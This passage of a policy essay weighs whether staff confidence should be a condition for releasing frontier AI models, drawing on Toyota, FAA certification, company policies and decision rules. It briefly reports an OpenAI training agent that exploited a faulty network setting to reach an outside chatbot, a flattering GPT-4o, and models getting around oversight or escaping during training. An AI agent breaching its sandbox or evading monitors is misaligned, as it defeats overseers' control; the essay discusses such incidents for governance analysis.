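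Toyota's factory workers stop production far more readily. A worker who notices a fault, such as a badly fitting part, pulls a cord above the line, which sets off a light and a tune. The team leader comes over to help while the line keeps moving. It stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station, usually within a minute. Even then, only one section stops at first, because spare cars between sections let the others keep running.

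Mishina (1992), in a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. A widely repeated comparison from the mid-2000s gives about 2,000 pulls a week at Georgetown and two at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. The two Toyota figures conflict, since Mishina's implies thousands of pulls a day. But even the lower one is so far above Ford's that counting errors probably don't explain the gap. Ford's workers had a cord too, so the difference must come from what workers expected to happen when they pulled it.

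Toyota's andon cord deals with faults that a worker can see and a team leader can often fix on the spot. It was never meant for a worry that the whole car is badly designed, and a worker with that worry is in much the same position as an engineer anywhere else.

### Engineers who sign for the regulator

Some engineers at aircraft companies do certification work for the FAA. If one of them refuses to sign, the company has to fix the problem, find another authorised engineer who disagrees, or take the matter to the FAA. This makes an individual's doubt unusually powerful, so managers have a strong reason to pressure that person, as Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees suggested.

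Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with the certification work that company engineers do for the FAA, and the supervisor can be fined personally. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning an engineer duties that conflict with that work. Engineers must report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and send credible cases to the FAA. The FAA now approves each of these engineers itself, and the company may not stop them from talking to FAA staff.

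The law has not ended the pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations. The agency said that in one case a Boeing employee pressed one of these engineers to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the engineer had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The case is discouraging, but more hopeful than those from 2016, because the engineer had a definite standard to point to and the regulator found out.

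An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation through pay is harder to ban than threats, and the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off first.

### What an AI release lacks

These powers seem to work best when they are easy to use, address a narrow question, require a named person to respond and protect the objector. By that standard, frontier AI companies are somewhere between the 1945 poll and NASA's dissent process. Internal objections at Anthropic and OpenAI reach people with power, unlike those of the Chicago scientists, but they do not stop anything by themselves.

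The hardest feature for AI companies to copy is how narrow a question the engineer has to answer. An aircraft certifier decides whether a particular part meets a particular rule, and can say no without claiming that the aircraft will crash. AI companies have few such rules. Their thresholds are often as broad as whether a model could replace an entire research staff, so an engineer who objects is disputing a judgement rather than pointing to a failed requirement. Some safeguards are easier to write specific rules for. A company could require a monitor to catch a minimum share of planted attacks, and an engineer could then refuse to certify a monitor that fell short.

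A duty to respond to objections would be much easier to introduce. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published procedure appears to require a named person to answer each one in writing before a release. The NRC's new deadline of 11 to 21 business days suggests that responses need not take months, though even three weeks is long for a company racing a competitor.

A California law in force since January 2026 has improved protection a little. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. But the law gives staff no power to delay a release, and monthly updates are slow when a launch may be days away. Unvested shares also give managers the same kind of quiet leverage that the panel found at Boeing.

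The biggest difference between an AI release and a car factory is how much is lost by stopping. Pulling Toyota's cord usually takes a minute of a team leader's time, so little is lost if a worker is wrong eleven times out of twelve. Delaying a frontier model may cost millions of dollars and upset hundreds of colleagues, so an engineer will want to be nearly certain before she tries to delay one. But most of the useful doubts in aviation and spaceflight came from people who were far from certain.

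## Should staff confidence be a condition of releasing an AI system?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules make staff confidence a condition of release, and neither European nor Californian law requires the companies to do so. Employees can raise concerns in several ways, a few of which could indirectly delay a release.

### Company policies and laws in late 2026

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company will deploy. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Before July, all staff with ordinary security clearance received the full report. They now get a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided that some evidence might be too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

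The 200 readers can compare the full report with the public one and object if the public version leaves out something important. An outside review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the omissions prevent outsiders from judging the risk. But only the two executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare the omissions that serious, so an employee who spots one still has to persuade one of them. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report since April. It could do so in response to staff doubts, but it is not required to.

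Anthropic's staff can also report a possible breach of the company's policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect whoever reports it from retaliation and update the board every quarter. But an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company followed every required step has no breach to report. She would have to raise her doubt in the internal feedback on the next risk report, which may not coincide with the release.

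日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence at its staged reviews falls short of its standard. In September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for these documents cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. No published account of the reviews or the guidelines mentions a minimum level of staff confidence. Any employee may propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but that right applies only after something has gone wrong.

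OpenAI's rules may soon change, because the company began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Other companies' policies also base a halt in development on capabilities and safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the usual condition is that a dangerous capability emerges before the company can put suitable safeguards in place.

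The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a staff survey. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and one of the code's examples is a company whose anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about serious risks and know how to do so. Since this is only an example, a company can comply without running a survey. Such surveys would be useful, but they wouldn't measure whether staff trust a particular model.

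According to TensorFeed, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must run an anonymous channel for staff concerns and, at least once a quarter, tell their officers and directors what staff have reported and how the company responded. Directors might therefore not hear about a concern raised in January until after a launch in March. The law protects safety staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who only senses something slightly wrong with a model would probably not qualify for this protection.

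A company that wanted to make staff confidence a condition of release would have to create that rule itself. The case for doing so depends on four claims: staff know things that tests miss, they will report what they know honestly, managers would otherwise ignore it, and acting on staff doubts prevents more harm than it causes.

### Do staff know things that tests miss?

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in either, because it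 happened much earlier in development.

A sceptic could reply that the information came from using the model, and that nobody had to ask employees how confident they felt. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. If monitoring covers everything, employees may have little to add.

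But monitors mostly find what somebody designed them to look for. Logs may also fail to show the shortcuts and half-understood repairs that developers know about. When an employee notices a new kind of failure, writing a test for it takes time, and until the test exists, her account may be the best evidence available. The claim that staff know things tests miss is therefore fairly strong, but it supports asking employees what they have seen more than it supports counting how many feel confident.

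### Will staff answer honestly if the release depends on it?

Having an outside body run the survey can reduce respondents' fear, but they may answer differently once their answers can stop a launch. Many have a financial reason to approve it. Suppose an engineer has $1.5 million in unvested shares and expects a delay to cut their value by 2 per cent, or $30,000. If she alone can block the release, an honest objection may cost her $30,000. If she is one of 120 respondents and sees a 5 per cent chance that her answer will decide the result, the expected cost is $1,500. Shares should therefore distort a large poll less than an individual veto, although colleagues who also hold shares may still press each other to approve.

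Staff who think nobody should build these models have the opposite incentive. They might put the risk at 50 per cent every time, hoping to block a release. The outside body can partly correct for this by comparing each answer with the same person's earlier ones, since an engineer who usually writes 2 per cent and now writes 15 probably has a reason. This requires answers from several releases, and the body must keep a code linking each person's answers, which weakens anonymity.

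Selective hiring is harder to correct, because an outside body can decide who is eligible for the survey, but the company decides whom it employs. Making staff confidence a condition of release would give the company a reason to prefer applicants who rarely object. A company can also lose its sceptics without planning to, because people who distrust its leaders tend to leave. Surveying those who left in the past year would help a little. But a company that has lost most of its sceptics could still pass an honest survey easily, and its result would mean less than the same result at a company that had kept them.

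Closer monitoring could also make staff less candid. Anthropic wants its log analysis to detect "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. The aim is security, but an employee who knows AI is reading the logs may hesitate to write down doubts on a company computer.

These problems don't make surveys useless, but they get worse as more depends on the result. Staff have less reason to exaggerate or hide a doubt if they know their answers will start an investigation rather than cancel a launch.

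### Would managers ignore the doubts otherwise?

AI companies have sometimes stopped work without a release condition requiring it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

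That pause followed an incident the monitors had recorded, so nobody had to rely on an employee's judgement. Unease without an incident seems to have less effect, as with the testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off. But nobody has counted the times managers quietly listened, so we don't know how often they ignore doubts that deserve attention. Even if they often do, requiring a named manager to answer each doubt in writing might solve much of the problem without making staff confidence a condition of release.

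Requiring staff approval could also make executives less careful. Now, Anthropic's two decision-makers cannot easily blame anyone else for a bad release. If 85 per cent of staff had approved it in an anonymous survey, the executives could say they had followed expert advice, and nobody could hold the anonymous respondents responsible.

The best remedy is to let staff block or delay a release but never authorise one. A named executive would still have to sign, give her own estimate of the risk, and explain any difference from the staff's estimate. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about how OpenAI divides these powers, makes a similar proposal for senior decision-makers. It criticises the process for treating decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, and recommends giving each of the four groups in the chain a veto. Some responsibility would probably still be lost, because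 executives could use a favourable survey as an excuse whatever the rules said.

### Does acting on doubt prevent more harm than it costs?

A company that delays a model may let a less careful rival release one first. Anthropic argues in its policy that if responsible developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to adopt common limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but has left open where the limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

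The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against two weeks of extra tests. Anthropic itself has agreed to delay in two cases. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors with such models have strong protections that it has not yet matched. It doesn't promise to delay in other cases, but says it would strongly consider a pause.

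How much a delay helps also depends on the type of harm. If a rival is about to sell a model that gives hackers the same help, a delay will prevent few attacks. But a delay can still prevent harm from a fault found only in one company's model, because a rival's release would not cause the same harm.

Competition also complicates the question put to staff. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use its reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. An employee might agree with both the warning and the decision because she thinks her company's model adds little to the danger. Her answer to "Is the risk acceptable?" would then be hard to interpret. A clearer question would be what harm this release might cause that would not happen without it.

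Delaying a model's public release also leaves in place the risk of using it inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models in the Hugging Face incident were undergoing internal tests with reduced safeguards. A condition on public release would not have stopped them. It could even increase the danger if the company used the delayed model more heavily itself.

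A company could reduce this problem by also consulting staff before internal deployment. OpenAI already holds a safety review at that point, so it would not need a new stage. Legal duties cover internal use less fully. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules covers it only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Consulting staff before internal deployment would still be too late if a model escaped during training.

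### When a delay is worth its cost

A committee can bring these considerations together in a simple rule. It should delay a release when

*f* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the risk that the release goes badly, *L* is the loss if it does, *f* is the share of the risk that the delay would remove, and *C* is the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile if *p* is above the cut-off, *C*/(*fL*).

Suppose a delay would do 1 unit of harm, a bad release would do 20, and the delay would halve the risk of a bad release. The cut-off is then 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10 per cent. In the earlier invented example, the risk was about 14 per cent when most staff had doubts and 2.6 per cent when they did not. At 14 per cent, a delay prevents an expected 0.5 × 0.14 × 20, or 1.4 units of harm, which is more than the 1 unit it does. At 2.6 per cent, it prevents only 0.26 units, so the company should release the model.

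One delay would cut the risk from 14 per cent to 7 per cent. A second delay that halved it again would prevent only 0.7 units of harm, so the company should release the model after the first. A rule that required staff to feel confident might hold the same model back for much longer.

The value of *f* depends on what the company does with the extra time. If nobody fixes anything, the same faults reach the public a month later, and *f* is close to zero. The values in this table are illustrative, with *L* still at 20 and *C* at 1.

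| What happens during the delay | *f* | Cut-off | At 14% risk | At 2.6% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers repair a known fault in a filter | 0.8 | 6% | Delay | Release |
| Testers look into a less specific worry | 0.5 | 10% | Delay | Release |
| Staff keep using a model whose main danger is internal | 0.2 | 25% | Release | Release |

In the last row, "release" means only that holding back the public version isn't worthwhile. The company may still have good reason to stop using the model internally.

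Under this rule, with *f* at 0.5, a staff survey can change the decision only if the loss is between about 15 and 78 times the cost of delay. If the loss is smaller, the company should release the model even if staff doubt it, and if the loss is larger, the company should delay even if staff are content. The loss from a possible catastrophe is likely to be far above that range, so the committee should look for ways to reduce the risk whatever the survey result.

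Within the range, the benefit can be modest. In the earlier example, staff doubted 220 of 1,000 releases, and 30 of those went badly. Delaying all 220 would lose 220 units but prevent half the harm from the 30 bad releases, or 300 units, for a net gain of 80. Delaying all 1,000 would produce a net loss of 500. If staff doubted 30 per cent of good releases instead of 20 per cent, delaying every doubted release would produce a net loss of 15. A company that doesn't know how often its staff raise false alarms cannot tell whether an automatic delay would do more good than harm.

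Much of the loss may also fall on people outside the company. If the company would bear only a quarter of it, managers who consider only the company's interests would use 5 instead of 20 for *L* and set the cut-off at 40 per cent. They could then release a model with a 14 per cent risk and, from their own point of view, be applying the rule correctly. This is a good reason to give outsiders some say in setting the values. Outsiders should also include in *C* the benefits that users lose during a delay.

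### Four designs for one imagined release

Suppose an outside body lists 120 people who know enough about a new model to judge it, and asks each to estimate the chance of a serious incident within 90 days of release. Ninety-six reply, of whom 18 say they don't know enough and 78 give a percentage. Fifty-one put the risk below 5 per cent, 15 between 5 and 10 per cent, and 12 above 10 per cent. Seven of those 12 worked on the filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, and all seven mention that nobody has tested the filter in sessions longer than an hour.

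The company could give these answers force in four ways.

| Design | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | Six engineers must each certify one safeguard | The engineer responsible for the cyberattack filter refuses until someone tests long sessions |
| Fixed threshold | No more than 15% of respondents may put the risk above 10% | The release fails if the company counts 78 respondents and passes if it counts 96 |
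| Automatic outside review | A review starts if at least 10% of those giving a percentage put the risk above 10% | Reviewers examine the filter before the executives decide |
| Mandatory disclosure | The company publishes the answers with the model's system card | The launch goes ahead, and outsiders learn about the 12 doubters |

Giving all 120 people a veto would be impractical. If each had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a good release and decided independently, they would block 91 per cent of good releases. Six certifiers would block 11 per cent on the same assumptions. The veto works well in this example because the engineer can name a missing test and the company can run it. It would work badly for a worry about the model as a whole, which no certifier would be responsible for.

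A company could get around the veto by appointing agreeable certifiers, or by dividing the work so that nobody is responsible for long sessions. A certifier could also abuse the veto, for instance by holding up a launch to win an unrelated argument. Requiring her to name the standard that the safeguard fails would limit such abuse, but only where a standard exists.

The fixed threshold is less objective than it looks. The 12 doubters are 15.4 per cent of the people who gave a percentage but only 12.5 per cent of everyone who replied, so the result depends on whether "don't know enough" counts as an answer. The company could also survey 40 more people who had barely used the model. If they all gave low numbers, the share of doubters would fall to about 10 per cent. Or it could repeat the survey after minor changes until it passed. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the chance of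 passing at least once in three attempts would be 87.5 per cent.

Staff could game the threshold just as easily. If the company counts only the 78 who gave a percentage, the release would pass with 11 doubters but not with 12. One engineer who believed the risk was 9 per cent could decide the result by writing 11 per cent. The threshold would also be arbitrary without a record of how often past doubts proved right.

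An automatic outside review gives people less reason to exaggerate, because a high answer starts an investigation and does not block the release by itself. It also separates some well-founded doubts from false alarms. Suppose that a review of each of the same 220 doubted releases costs a fifth as much as a delay. If reviewers recommend delaying 24 of the 30 bad releases and 19 of the 190 good ones, the delays prevent 240 units of harm. The reviews cost 44 units and the delays 43, leaving a net gain of 153 units, nearly twice the gain from delaying all 220. If the reviewers did no better than tossing a coin, the net result would be a loss of 4 units.

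The quality of the review therefore matters, and a company can weaken it in several ways. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company as assessors. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce, a nonprofit research group and one of the four, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

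The terms for publishing would especially limit a review of staff doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the imagined release, a reviewer under those terms could test the filter in long sessions and publish the failure, subject to redactions. But if seven engineers said a manager had told them to skip the test, and no document showed it, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, although the board's safety committee will receive its full findings.

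Reviews also take time. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Both studies are broad, and testing one filter would be quicker. But reviewers would need access and background knowledge before the doubts arose, so a company would have to keep a team ready between releases.

Anthropic could adopt this design with fairly small changes, because the Trust can already request a review and must approve the reviewers. The Trust could announce that it will request a review whenever staff doubts reach a certain level. Currently, the Trust receives the internal feedback only after the executives have approved a risk report, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. For the review to inform the release decision, Anthropic would have to collect the doubts earlier and hold the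 release until the review was finished.

Mandatory disclosure is the least burdensome design, but it would not directly stop any release. Regulators, customers and journalists would see that 12 people put the risk above 10 per cent, and could ask why. After 90 days, they could compare the answers with what happened. If companies disclosed the answers for every release, they would gradually build up the evidence needed to judge how much weight such doubts deserve, at least for less serious incidents.

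The company could hide the important answers without lying. The median answer is below 5 per cent, so it could announce that its typical engineer thought the risk was that low and never mention the filter team. It could also ask a vaguer question next time. Publication also discourages candour, because a company whose staff answer frankly will look more dangerous than a rival whose staff are afraid to. Regulators could prevent some of this by setting the questions and requiring every company to publish the full spread of answers.

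A company that adopts any of the four designs voluntarily can also drop it. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It then replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic openly said the change was a response to competition, but Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A staff-confidence condition would face the same pressure the first time it blocked a valuable release.

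A law would be harder to abandon, though legislators would have to define which staff are eligible at companies organised in very different ways. Disclosure and outside review would probably be easier to legislate than a veto or a threshold, because a regulator can check that a survey took place and that reviewers got the access they needed without deciding whether the engineers' doubts were right.
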